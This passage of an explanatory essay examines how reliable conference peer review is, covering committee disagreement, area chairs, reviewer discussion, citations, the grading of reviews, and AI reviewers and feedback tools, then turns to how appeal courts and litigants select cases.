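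Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimated the disagreement between committees without duplicating any reviews, using public scores and decisions for 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. Huang first estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the papers and how much from the reviewers, then modelled the probability that an area chair would accept a paper given the average and spread of its scores. Huang then simulated two committees for each paper. With the usual number of reviewers in each year, the two committees disagreed 20–25% of the time.

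The second model suggests that area chairs mostly follow the average score. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, it would pick the accepted one about 93% of the time without information on what the reviewers wrote.

In Huang's main simulation, area chairs accepted every paper with at least a 50% chance of acceptance under the model, so the same scores always led to the same decision. For 2021, with four reviewers on each committee and an acceptance rate that matched the NeurIPS experiment's, the simulated committees disagreed on 21.9% of papers. Huang then had area chairs decide by chance, so that a paper with a 70% chance of acceptance was accepted 70% of the time. Disagreement rose to 25.7%, close to the 26.6% in the real experiment.

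On these figures, noise at the decision stage adds at most 3.8 percentage points, and the choice of reviewers accounts for the rest. The 3.8 points are an upper limit because the simulation treats every departure from the scores as random. But an area chair may reject a high-scoring paper because of a real error in a proof, and a second area chair might well do the same.

The estimate is fairly uncertain. Huang, an independent researcher working alone, calls the study exploratory and made several important choices after seeing results. The match with NeurIPS is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when Huang made the simulated reviewers much noisier and removed the area chairs' noise, the disagreement rate was 25.6%, which fits the experiment about as well.

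By a rough check, area chairs in the 2021 experiment decided about as consistently as a simple score cut-off would have. The two committees' average final scores for the same paper had a correlation of 0.586, where 1 would be perfect. If scores follow a bell curve and each committee accepts the 22.7% of papers with the highest averages, that correlation implies disagreement on about 22% of papers. The committees actually disagreed on 23%.

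Their decisions may still have been more accurate than a cut-off. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly but choose badly. They add that inconsistent mistakes may be preferable to consistent ones, which could shut out the same kind of paper every time.

More reviewers would make decisions more consistent. In Huang's simulations, going from two reviewers to four lowered disagreement by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the year. The conferences' growth seems to have done little harm. Huang found no reliable trend at ICLR while submissions rose 24-fold, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that NeurIPS decisions were more arbitrary in 2021 than in 2014.

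### Which criticisms reach the area chair's note

Area chairs are more useful than an average of reviewers' scores if they can tell good criticisms from bad ones. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, using reviews from the 2021 experiment. They took the 298 duplicated papers that the conference accepted, which had 2,319 reviews and 596 area-chair notes, one from each committee per paper. An AI model split the reviews and notes into 25,868 claims and matched those that raised the same issue.

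Reviewers mostly noticed different things. The seven or eight reviewers of a typical paper raised 27 distinct issues, and 81% of those issues were each mentioned by only one reviewer. Only about a third of reviewers' claims matched anything from the other committee, even when a general complaint and a more specific version of it counted as a match.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how many issues the reviewers had left unmentioned, with a method that ecologists use to count species. If most species in a survey turn up only once, there are probably many more still unseen. They estimated that enough reviewers of the same kind would eventually raise a total of about 90 issues on a typical paper. One reviewer raises about 6% of these, and a committee about 18%.

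Area chairs therefore have to choose from a long and scattered list of issues. Committees raised 18 on average, while the area chair's note contained about four claims. These figures exclude 114 notes that contained no claims about the paper. An issue was much more likely to appear in the note if several reviewers had raised it.

| Reviewers who raised the issue | Number of issues | Share that reached the note |
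|---|---|---|
| One | 7,607 | 5.7% |
| Two | 783 | 27.1% |
| Three or more | 416 | 56.5% |

Criticisms raised by only one reviewer were so common that they still made up about half of the reviewers' criticisms that area chairs took up. Area chairs also seem to have added points of their own, since 45% of the claims in their notes matched nothing in the reviews they had read.

Favouring points that several reviewers make is sensible if those points are more often correct. To test whether they are, Liu and colleagues had an AI model check 7,747 claims about 101 of the papers against the text of those papers. The model had to quote a contradictory passage to refute a claim, and had to search for at least three relevant terms before upholding a claim that something was missing. It upheld 29% of the claims and refuted 15%. The rest were partly right or impossible to settle.

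Issues that the paper bore out were no more likely to reach the area chair's note than issues it didn't. Area chairs kept about 5% of the issues that only one reviewer had raised, whether the model had upheld them, refuted them or found them partly right. They kept between 30% and 41% of the issues that several reviewers had raised, with no clear differences between the verdicts. If leaving out an issue counts as overturning the reviewer, area chairs overturned about 95% of lone criticisms, whether right or wrong.

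Agreement between reviewers wasn't a sign that a claim was true either. Claims made by both committees were upheld and refuted at almost the same rates as claims made by only one. This is surprising, because independent reviewers who make the same point should be more likely to be right. Perhaps reviewers agree on what is easy to notice, such as a missing comparison with another method, and make the same mistakes about it.

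The way the model checked claims could also explain the result. It read the published versions of the papers, not the drafts the reviewers saw. If a reviewer correctly complained that an experiment was missing and the authors then added it, the model would mark the complaint as refuted. About 89% of the refuted claims were complaints that something was missing, so this could have happened often. Authors are probably most likely to fix a problem if several reviewers raised it or the area chair repeated it. The check would then count the best criticisms as mistakes, which could hide a real tendency of area chairs to keep them.

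The model also couldn't confirm that a step in a proof was wrong, only that a paper lacked something, and criticism of errors may matter much more than criticism of omissions. It judged 48 of 50 test complaints correctly, but these were simple, made-up claims that a paper left out a particular sentence.

The sample also lacks papers that both committees rejected, where area chairs would most often describe a decisive flaw. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about two-thirds of the papers, so the overlap between committees may be lower than for ordinary papers.

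Finally, an area chair's note has a narrower purpose than the reviews. A correct complaint about a missing reference may not belong in it, and the area chair may have considered a criticism carefully before leaving it out. The study is good evidence that area chairs' notes reflect how many reviewers raise an issue, but much weaker evidence that area chairs can't tell right criticisms from wrong ones.

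Liu and colleagues suggest giving all reviewers the same checklist of common problems, already filled in for the paper by an AI model. They asked 20 people to rank sets of NeurIPS papers. Participants put 48% of pairs in the wrong order without the checklist, about what chance would produce, and 22% with it. The researchers took the right order from the original NeurIPS scores, so the checklist brought people closer to the average reviewer, who may also be mistaken. A shared checklist can also lead reviewers to make the same errors. In simulations with AI reviewers on NeurIPS papers, the checklist helped small committees a good deal, but committees of about ten did equally well without it.

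### What discussion changes

Area chairs usually decide after the reviewers have discussed a paper, so some of the agreement they see may have come from the discussion. Discussion makes decisions more accurate if reviewers correct each other's mistakes, but not if some merely give in to the others.

If reviewers tend to follow whoever speaks first, as in an informational cascade, the outcome could depend on who opens the discussion. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) tested this at ICML, a third large machine-learning conference, in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. They selected 1,544 papers that seemed likely to be borderline and whose reviewers had given differing scores. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for 755 papers chosen at random, and the least favourable to open it for the other 789. They then asked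 the reviewer at the opposite extreme to join in, so that similar reviewers would take part in both groups.

Enough reviewers complied to create a large gap between the two groups in the scores of those who spoke first. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers who opened the discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. If the first speaker swayed the others, the conference should have accepted a larger share of papers in the first group. It accepted a slightly smaller share (21% against 25%), and the difference could be due to chance. Conference reviewers write their reviews before they see anyone else's and explain their reasons, which may protect them from a cascade.

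The typical spread of reviewers' scores on a paper did fall by about a fifth, but the average score hardly changed. This kind of compromise makes a group look surer of its verdict without changing it.

Reviewers might also cling to their own first opinion. In *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review*, Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2023) recruited 108 researchers to review a fake paper. Half of them saw an animated graph in which the paper's method greatly improved results. The other half saw the graph frozen on an early frame, where the improvement was tiny. After this second group had scored the paper, Liu and colleagues told them that a technical fault had stopped the animation, showed them the full graph and let them revise their scores.

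Reviewers who first saw the frozen graph gave the paper an average of 5.5 out of 10, which rose to 5.9 after they saw the full graph. Reviewers who saw the full graph from the start gave it 6.0. On how well the evidence supported the conclusions, the first group's revised average was slightly higher than the second group's. There was no significant evidence that reviewers stuck to their first scores, although only 15 of the 54 changed their overall score.

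The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, because scores varied a lot between reviewers and the frozen graph had lowered the overall score by only half a point. Real reviewers may also be more stubborn, since their colleagues can see them change their minds. At a 2018 language-technology conference, which the same researchers cite, 13% of scores changed after authors replied to their reviews, and this probably affected the decision on only 6.6% of papers.

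Reviewers can be quite responsive to each other's scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from fictitious reviewers. They also cite three studies of grant panels, including one by Pier and colleagues from 2017, in which reviewers disagreed much less after discussion.

It is less clear that the panels' conclusions became more reliable. According to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, earlier work on larger panels found that discussion reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a similar result from reviews of the quality of medical care, where paired reviewers agreed more with each other after discussion, but no more with other pairs who had reviewed the same case. If discussion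 helped reviewers find the right answer, separate pairs should also have moved closer together.

The NeurIPS experiments show much the same pattern. In 2021, discussion barely changed the correlation between the two committees' average scores, which was 0.575 before and 0.586 after. The 2014 scores also suggest that reviewers on the same committee agreed partly for reasons other than the paper. If half of the variation in single reviewers' scores is personal opinion, averaging three reviewers should cancel much of it, and two committees' averages should correlate at about 0.75. The actual figure was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with 0.50, the model's prediction for single reviewers. A plausible explanation for the low correlation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other, which made personal opinion look like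 a smaller share of the variation than it was.

None of these studies shows that discussion makes decisions worse. It may still help in the few cases where a reviewer has spotted a serious error and can convince the others. But an area chair shouldn't treat three reviewers who agree after a discussion as three independent opinions. Their scores from before the discussion are better evidence of how much they really agreed.

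### Judging the choices by later citations

An editor who often decides differently from how another editor would may still choose good papers. One way to check is to count how often other researchers later cite those papers.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' average quality scores with the papers' citations. Among the 414 accepted papers, the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05, with a standard error of about the same size). Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace, papers with higher scores tended to receive more citations (a correlation of 0.22). They conclude that the conference was good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

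The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Accepted papers nearly all have high scores, and a narrow range of scores weakens any correlation. If scores followed a bell curve, the conference accepted the top quarter by score, and scores predicted citations equally well at every level, then a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would correspond to about 0.15 among the accepted ones. The observed 0.05 is only about two standard errors below that.

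Reviewers also did somewhat better when the form asked them directly whether a paper might have a major impact. Their answers correlated with the citations of accepted papers at 0.16. Their confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best (0.25), perhaps because clearly written papers make reviewers confident and attract readers.

This is a fair record for a process whose main task is to reject three papers in four. Reviewers could tell weaker submissions from stronger ones to some extent, and the conference was least reliable at ranking papers it was going to accept anyway. But it made some large mistakes. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

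Citations measure influence, which is only part of what editors look for. A flawed paper on a popular topic can be cited far more often than a careful one in a small field. Acceptance by a famous conference or journal also brings readers, so accepted papers would probably receive more citations than rejected ones even if the editors had chosen by lottery. Comparing accepted papers only with each other avoids this problem, but it cannot show whether the editor was right to reject the others. Cortes and Lawrence could find no trace of nearly half of the rejected papers from 2014, and nobody knows how many citations those papers would have received.

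These correlations also test the reviewers' scores more than the area chairs' decisions. To measure what an editor adds, researchers would have to compare accepted and rejected papers with similar scores, and adjust for the extra readers that acceptance brings. The 2021 experiment allows a cleaner comparison, because the conference accepted all 99 papers that both committees recommended and 199 of the 203 that only one recommended, so both groups gained those readers. If the first group later received more citations than the second, that would show that the second committee's opinion helps predict a paper's influence.

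Authors can also limit the harm of a wrongful rejection by submitting the paper elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found 427 of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 in other journals and conferences, many of them among the best in the field. Sah and Stiglitz called this kind of system, in which one approval is enough, a polyarchy. If each committee accepts 68% of deserving papers and 9% of the others, as in the earlier calculation, and committees err independently, 90% of the deserving papers will be accepted within two attempts, along with about 18% of the rest. Each further attempt also takes the time of three or four more reviewers and another area chair.

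## Experiments in which people grade reviews

An area chair has to decide how much weight each review deserves. If people could recognise a good review more reliably than a good paper, this would be easier than judging the paper afresh. There is some reason to expect that they can, because someone who reads a criticism knows where to look, and checking a problem is usually less work than finding it.

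Conferences also give awards to good reviewers, and many research funders record who reviews well. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 systematic review, reports that trials of ways to improve reviewing at biomedical journals mostly measure success by editors' ratings of the reviews. It questions the validity of some of those ratings.

### Padding a review

*Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of such ratings, run at NeurIPS 2022. In it, 7,740 volunteers made 24,638 evaluations of 9,870 reviews. The evaluators included the papers' authors, reviewers and area chairs, as well as outsiders who knew the subject. They gave each review an overall score from 1 to 7 and rated, on five-point scales, whether the reviewer had understood the paper, covered everything required, supported the judgments and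 given constructive advice.

In a randomised trial, 458 of the outsiders each evaluated one of ten reviews. About half saw the review as written. The rest saw a version that the researchers had padded by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and spelling out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding new content.

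Padding reviews with empty words also raised their average score by 0.56 points, from 3.73 to 4.29. This is a large effect, nearly three-quarters of the standard deviation of true review quality, which is about 0.76 points in the researchers' statistical model. Evaluators who had served as area chairs gave padded reviews higher scores too, but the increase was somewhat smaller (0.39 points). All four of the narrower ratings also rose, especially the one for coverage.

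These evaluators hadn't handled the paper, and nothing depended on their scores. An area chair who knows the paper well might notice the repetition. Length is usually a sensible clue, since a reviewer with more to criticise needs more words, but it stops being one once reviewers know that someone is grading them.

Authors had a different bias, towards favourable reviews of their own papers. Goldberg and colleagues found 418 cases in which an author had evaluated one favourable and one unfavourable review of the same paper. The two reviews were similar in length, and other evaluators had scored them within a point of each other. The authors scored the unfavourable review 1.41 points lower on average. Authors know their papers best, and a few of the unfavourable reviewers may have misunderstood them. However, the other groups of evaluators showed no strong preference for favourable reviews,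 so disappointment is the likelier explanation.

To measure disagreement, the researchers took pairs of evaluators who had scored the same two reviews and checked whether both gave the same review the higher score. Excluding ties, evaluators disagreed 28–32% of the time, depending on the question, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Reviewers of papers at NeurIPS 2016 disagreed 25–30% of the time on the same measure. If one of the two reviews is in fact better and evaluators err independently, 30% disagreement means that each evaluator picks the better one about 82% of the time.

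The researchers used the same statistical model that Cortes and Lawrence applied to paper scores at NeurIPS 2014. The results suggest that reviews are, if anything, harder to grade than papers. Based on the published estimates, a review's quality explains about 34% of the variation in a single score from a reviewer or area chair, whereas a paper's quality explained 45%. This may be partly because reviews differ less in quality than papers do, which makes them harder to tell apart.

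### Grading one criticism at a time

Perhaps the evaluators disagreed because the question was too vague. If a review contains one excellent point and five poor ones, people can reasonably differ about what overall score it deserves. It should be easier to judge whether a particular criticism is correct.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, by Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and three AI systems. The scientists first decided whether a criticism was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they graded its significance on three levels. If they found it at least marginally significant, they then decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

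Two scientists independently graded the same 908 criticisms, from 27 of the papers.

| Question | Criticisms compared | Same answer | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 908 | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 743 | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 583 | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The last two columns correct for chance agreement in different ways. Both subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by the largest possible margin above chance. Because they define chance differently, agreement on correctness rates as fair on one measure and almost perfect on the other.

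The scientists marked about 89% of the criticisms as correct. Two graders who gave that answer at random 89% of the time would agree on about 80% of cases (0.89² + 0.11²). Kappa uses this figure as chance agreement, so the observed 85.8% is only a small improvement. Gwet's AC1 is based on the assumptions that graders guess only when a case is hard, and that hard cases are rare if nearly all the answers are the same. This puts chance agreement at only 20% (2 × 0.89 × 0.11), so 85.8% looks excellent. The two statistics are closer for the answers about significance, which were more evenly spread.

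Kim and colleagues prefer AC1 because of this problem with kappa, which also arose with mammogram readers. But kappa is more useful to an editor who wants to weed out bad criticisms, because the scientists often disagreed about which ones were wrong. The two scientists agreed that 743 criticisms were correct and 36 were wrong, and they disagreed on the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only 36% of the time. A grader who marked every criticism correct without reading any would have matched a scientist's answer 89% of the time, while the scientists matched each other 86% of the time.

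### Do narrower questions help?

These results only weakly support the idea that people can grade narrow questions reliably but not overall quality. Raw agreement was much higher on correctness than on significance, but mainly because most criticisms were correct. Measured by kappa, the scientists agreed no more on correctness than on significance, and less on evidence. They gave a criticism the same grades on all three questions only 49% of the time. At NeurIPS, evaluators also disagreed about as often on the four narrower ratings as on the overall score.

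The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement about correctness. Kim and colleagues told the scientists to mark a criticism as not correct if it was unclear or if they had even a slight doubt about any part of it. A strict grader and a lenient one could agree about the facts but apply that rule differently.

Whether a criticism contains something to look up seems to be a better predictor of agreement. When two scientists judged whether criticisms were correct, their agreement had a kappa of 0.47 for criticisms written by AI systems and 0.12 for those written by people. Based on the published figures, when one scientist called an AI system's criticism wrong, the other agreed more than half of the time, compared with about a fifth of the time for human criticisms.

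The AI systems had to attach quotations from the paper, its code or other research to each criticism. One of their most common mistakes was complaining that something was missing when it was in the paper. In one case, an AI reviewer objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias in its data, and the scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction. Human reviewers were more likely to write informally, or to ask whether the authors would consider another method. Such questions are hard to grade as correct or incorrect.

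So people can probably agree on whether a criticism is correct when a particular passage would settle it. That is only of limited help to an area chair, because whether a paper is accepted usually depends on how much its faults matter. When both scientists thought a criticism was correct, they still disagreed about its significance 40% of the time.

### Human and AI reviewers compared

The Nature study mainly aimed to compare human reviewers with AI ones. On the average paper, the scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the human reviewer they rated best on that paper. GPT-5.2's criticisms were less often correct (86.2% against 92.3%), but the correct ones were more often significant.

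The comparison probably favours the AI systems. Each could make at most five criticisms and was told to include only major ones, while human reviewers made about nine on average, many of them minor. A person who adds three useful small corrections to five serious objections does worse on this measure, even though the corrections help the author. The AI criticisms also came with long explanations, and the NeurIPS trial suggests that graders rate longer reviews higher. The scientists knew which reviews came from AI systems, which could have biased their grades in either direction.

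The AI systems also tended to repeat each other. In about 21% of pairs of criticisms from two different AI systems, both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds fewer new criticisms than a second person does.

Kim and colleagues then had AI models grade the same 908 criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 did best on correctness, matching the main scientist 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the second scientist did, but marking every criticism correct would have matched about as often. On significance, the models agreed closely with each other (AC1 of 0.83 to 0.88) but much less with the scientists (0.43 to 0.55). The models seem to share a standard that people don't, but their agreement doesn't show that it is a better one.

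Among the criticisms on which both scientists agreed, GPT-5.4, one of these models, rejected 23 of the 36 wrong ones, a correction rate of 64%, and 41 of the 743 right ones, a wrongful-overturn rate of 5.5%. The first rate is about 12 times the second, below the break-even ratio of about 21. An editor who deleted everything the model rejected would therefore lose 41 good criticisms to remove 23 bad ones. The study's overall agreement rates imply that the model made more errors than these counts include, so the real loss may be larger.

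### Editors' ratings and planted errors

Graders may agree closely and still all reward the wrong thing. One way to test this is to plant errors in a manuscript and see whether the reviewers whom editors rate highly find more of them.

In a 1998 *JAMA* study, Callaham and colleagues compared editors' ratings of reviewers with how many flaws the reviewers reported in a test manuscript. Over three and a half years, a journal's editors rated 4,161 reviews by 395 reviewers on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers also sent reviewers a fictitious manuscript with known flaws, and 124 of them reviewed it. Reviewers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws they reported. Highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones.

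This is the best evidence that grades of reviews measure something real. The editors' ratings predicted performance on a test with known answers moderately well. But the researchers averaged each reviewer's ratings, over a mean of more than ten reviews, which cancels much of the noise in single ratings. The result supports keeping records of who reviews well, but it doesn't show that an editor can tell from one review whether the reviewer has missed a serious flaw.

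Simpler measures could not replace the ratings. Ratings were somewhat higher for reviewers who recommended acceptance less often (a correlation of −0.34) and for those whose recommendations matched the editor's decisions (0.26), but both correlations were weak. Neither measure predicted well how many planted flaws a reviewer would find. Agreement with the editor may reflect shared taste rather than good reviewing.

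Later attempts to improve rating scales have not removed the disagreement between editors. *Development and Validation of a Scoring Rubric for Editorial Evaluation*, a 2024 pilot study, reports that earlier scales achieved only modest reliability. It argues that this is partly because experts have different experiences and priorities, which would also explain the scientists' disagreements about significance.

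### Critiques of critiques

Questions with known answers allow a more direct test of whether reviews are easier to judge than the original work. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) used such questions in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* to study how people could supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for them to check directly. If a critique is easier to judge than an answer, and a critique of that critique is easier still, people might be able to supervise these systems by judging critiques instead of answers.

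Their first experiments involved only people. They gave 32 graduates five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions, taken from Chinese school, university and civil-service exams. Some participants answered a question and explained their reasoning. Others saw two such answers, wrote a critique comparing them and gave their own answer. At the next level, participants saw both answers and two critiques, then gave their own answer.

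Participants at the higher levels had an advantage because other people had already worked on the question. A critique of critiques involves five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the final judgment. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with a majority vote among five separate answers, and with a vote among enough critiques to require similar effort.

| Percentage correct | One answer | One critique | One critique of critiques | Vote among answers | Vote among critiques |
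|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 55.8 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 77.1 |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 84.9 |
| Average | 64.3 | 75.7 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 78.8 |

The critique of critiques beat a vote among answers in every set, by 4.5 percentage points on average. It also beat a simple vote among the four opinions that the participant had just read, by 3 to 9 points, so participants were doing more than siding with the majority, and reading other people's reasons seems to help.

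The evidence for critiquing critiques is much weaker. A critique of critiques beat a vote among critiques by only 1.6 points on average, or one question in 64. Most of the improvement came from the first level of review, where a single critique of two answers was as accurate as a vote among five. The researchers tried a third level on the English and mathematics questions, which raised accuracy to 67.2% and 93.8%, about 3 to 4 points above the best vote at equal effort. With so few questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

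Wen and colleagues also conclude that each level is easier than the one before. Participants did spend less time on the critique of critiques than on the critique in four of the five sets, and they were usually more confident. But that might be because someone had already done much of the work. The researchers measured whether participants chose the right answer to the exam question, not whether they could tell a sound critique from an unsound one.

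The pattern was less consistent when people judged answers and critiques written by AI models, on questions that most participants found too hard. People who read the models' work did better than the models. The first critique usually helped, but a third level of critique lowered accuracy in three of four comparisons.

AI models gained little from extra levels when they did all the work themselves. The researchers tested how Qwen2.5 14B, a small model from 2024, critiqued pairs of earlier answers to difficult questions. Its critique reached the right answer 98.4% of the time when both earlier answers were right, 1.1% when both were wrong, and 55.5% when they conflicted. The model was of little use as a reviewer because it almost always went along with answers that agreed and could barely settle disagreements.

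Exam questions have one right answer, and a reader can follow the reasoning to see where it goes wrong. Most reviews of scientific papers can't be checked this way, but a reviewer's claim that a proof contains a mistake may be an exception. It might therefore help for an area chair to ask a second expert to examine that step and the reviewer's objection to it. The exam experiments offer little guidance on a claim that the results are not interesting enough.

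### AI feedback on reviewers' drafts

A second reader can also help the reviewer improve a review, without having the power to overrule it. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial of nearly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025. The trial assigned about half of the reviews to get comments from an AI system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5, which looked for vague criticisms, questions that the submitted paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. The system posted its suggestions an hour after a reviewer submitted a review. Only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see them, and the reviewer was free to ignore them.

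Of the reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group, so about a third of the revisions would probably have happened anyway. The researchers used an AI model to compare drafts with final versions and estimated that reviewers had adopted 12,222 of the system's nearly 70,000 suggestions.

Most of the suggestions were requests for more detail. One reviewer had complained that a paper tested its method on only one kind of visual task. The system suggested asking how the method might work on two other kinds, and the reviewer copied the questions almost word for word. This gave the author more specific questions to answer but didn't change the criticism.

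The system rarely pointed out misunderstandings, because the researchers had told it to do so only when it was certain and could quote the relevant passage. Reviewers did not always drop the point when it did. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models. The system replied that a table in the paper seemed to report this, and the reviewer asked for results on a newer Llama model instead.

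ICLR reviewers who revised their reviews after receiving comments added 80 words on average. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases. Length may explain some of that preference but is unlikely to explain all of it, since nearly 500 words of padding in the NeurIPS trial made a review score higher only 64% of the time. The comparison is rough because the ICLR judges compared two versions of the same review, while the NeurIPS evaluators saw only one.

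Thakkar and colleagues also chose the 100 pairs from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the system's suggestions, so the 89% reflects its successes rather than its average effect. Nearly three-quarters of the reviewers who got comments changed nothing of substance. Among all reviewers assigned to receive comments, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

The comments had small effects on the discussion that followed. Authors' replies were 6% longer, and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. Slightly more reviewers changed a score (31.7% against 30.6%), but the average change in scores was no different.

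The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review assigned to get AI comments, and 30.8% of papers with none. The difference could be due to chance, and the trial was large enough to make a true rise of much more than 3 points unlikely. But the acceptance rate is a poor test of whether decisions improved. Clearer reviews could lead area chairs to accept more good papers and reject just as many more bad ones, which would leave the rate unchanged. A better test would be to give the same papers to two committees, as NeurIPS did in 2014 and 2021, and have reviewers on both committees get AI comments on their reviews for half of the papers. If the committees agreed more often on that half, the comments would have made decisions more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate.

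## Criminal appeals by people later proved innocent

In some criminal cases, DNA from the crime scene, analysed years after the trial, can prove that the person in prison did not commit the crime. Researchers can then examine how the appeal courts handled the wrong verdict, whereas no later test can show whether a conference was right to accept a paper.

### What an appeal court reviews

In the United States, where most of this evidence comes from, appeal judges work from the trial record, hear no witnesses and mostly accept the jury's view of the facts. They mainly check whether the trial judge made a legal error, such as letting the jury hear inadmissible evidence. A defendant can also argue that the evidence was too weak for a conviction, but this rarely works. The judges must view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational juror could have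 found guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A confident eyewitness's testimony is often enough to meet that standard, even if it is mistaken.

A proven legal error doesn't always lead to a new trial. Under the harmless error rule, a conviction stands if the error did not contribute to the verdict. For many constitutional errors, the prosecution has to prove this beyond a reasonable doubt. A prisoner who claims that the defence lawyer was incompetent or that the prosecution concealed evidence has to show a reasonable probability that the trial would otherwise have ended differently. Judges are supposed to ask only how the error affected the jury. That is hard to answer without considering how strong the other evidence was, so they still form a view about guilt, even though they may not retry the facts.

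A prisoner can seek up to three rounds of review. The first is the direct appeal, which goes up through the state's courts. In the second, state post-conviction review, the prisoner goes through the state courts again and can raise matters outside the trial record, such as a witness the defence lawyer never called. In the third, federal habeas corpus, a federal court considers whether the state is holding the prisoner in breach of the US Constitution. The later rounds have strict procedural rules, and some states don't provide a lawyer for them.

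### Which cases reach a higher court

The US Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews. In the term that began in October 2024, it reversed 47 of 63, or 74.6%, according to Ballotpedia's *SCOTUS case reversal rates*. The average since 2007 is 71.4%.

These figures do not mean that lower courts are usually wrong. The Supreme Court receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions a term and hears a case only if four of the nine justices vote to. The 47 reversals were therefore fewer than 1% of the decisions it was asked to review. Justices have little reason to take a case if they agree with the lower court, unless they want to settle a disputed point of law. Choosing cases this way can save money. Shavell (2010) argues that when an appeal has a moderate chance of success, a court should first decide whether it is worth a full hearing.

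Reversal rates are also an unreliable way to compare lower courts, because the Supreme Court may decide only a few cases from each. SCOTUSblog's *Stat Pack for the 2024-25 Term* (2025) gives a reversal rate of 100% for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, based on only four cases. The rate for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, was 77%, based on 13 cases.

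Changes in reversal rates over time can also mislead. The Supreme Court ruled in 68 cases in the 2025–26 term (Ballotpedia, *Robe & Gavel*, 2026). *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reports that the court found fault with the federal appeal courts less often than in recent terms. But *The Term of the Summary Reversal* (Vladeck) counts eight summary reversals by June, compared with two in the whole of the previous term and none in the one before. In a summary reversal, the justices overturn a decision without full written arguments or a hearing. Including these cases raises the reversal rate because every one of them is a reversal.

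The parties also select cases, by deciding which disputes to settle. The classic account is *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, which Priest and Klein circulated in 1982 and published in 1984. In their model, each side estimates the strength of the plaintiff's case, with some error. The two sides go to trial if

P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S)/J

where P<sub>p</sub> and P<sub>d</sub> are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning, C is the cost of a trial to both sides together, S is the cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake.

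Disagreements about the strength of a case are most likely to lead to a trial when the case is close. Suppose the defendant rates the plaintiff's case one standard deviation weaker than the plaintiff does. If the plaintiff thinks the case is on the legal borderline, the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. If the plaintiff thinks the case falls two standard deviations short of the borderline, those estimates drop to about 2% and 0.1%. If a trial costs more than a settlement by 10% of the amount at stake, the first case goes to trial and the second settles.

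Priest and Klein predicted that plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard, if both sides had equal stakes and could predict outcomes accurately. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), report only modest support for this prediction, but say research has largely confirmed the more basic point that litigated cases are not a random sample of disputes.

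Criminal appeals are selected differently. A prosecutor who has already won has little reason to settle, and a prisoner with a long sentence has much to gain from even a weak appeal. Prisoners therefore appeal hopeless cases as well as strong ones, and reversal rates are low.

### Two hundred people cleared by DNA

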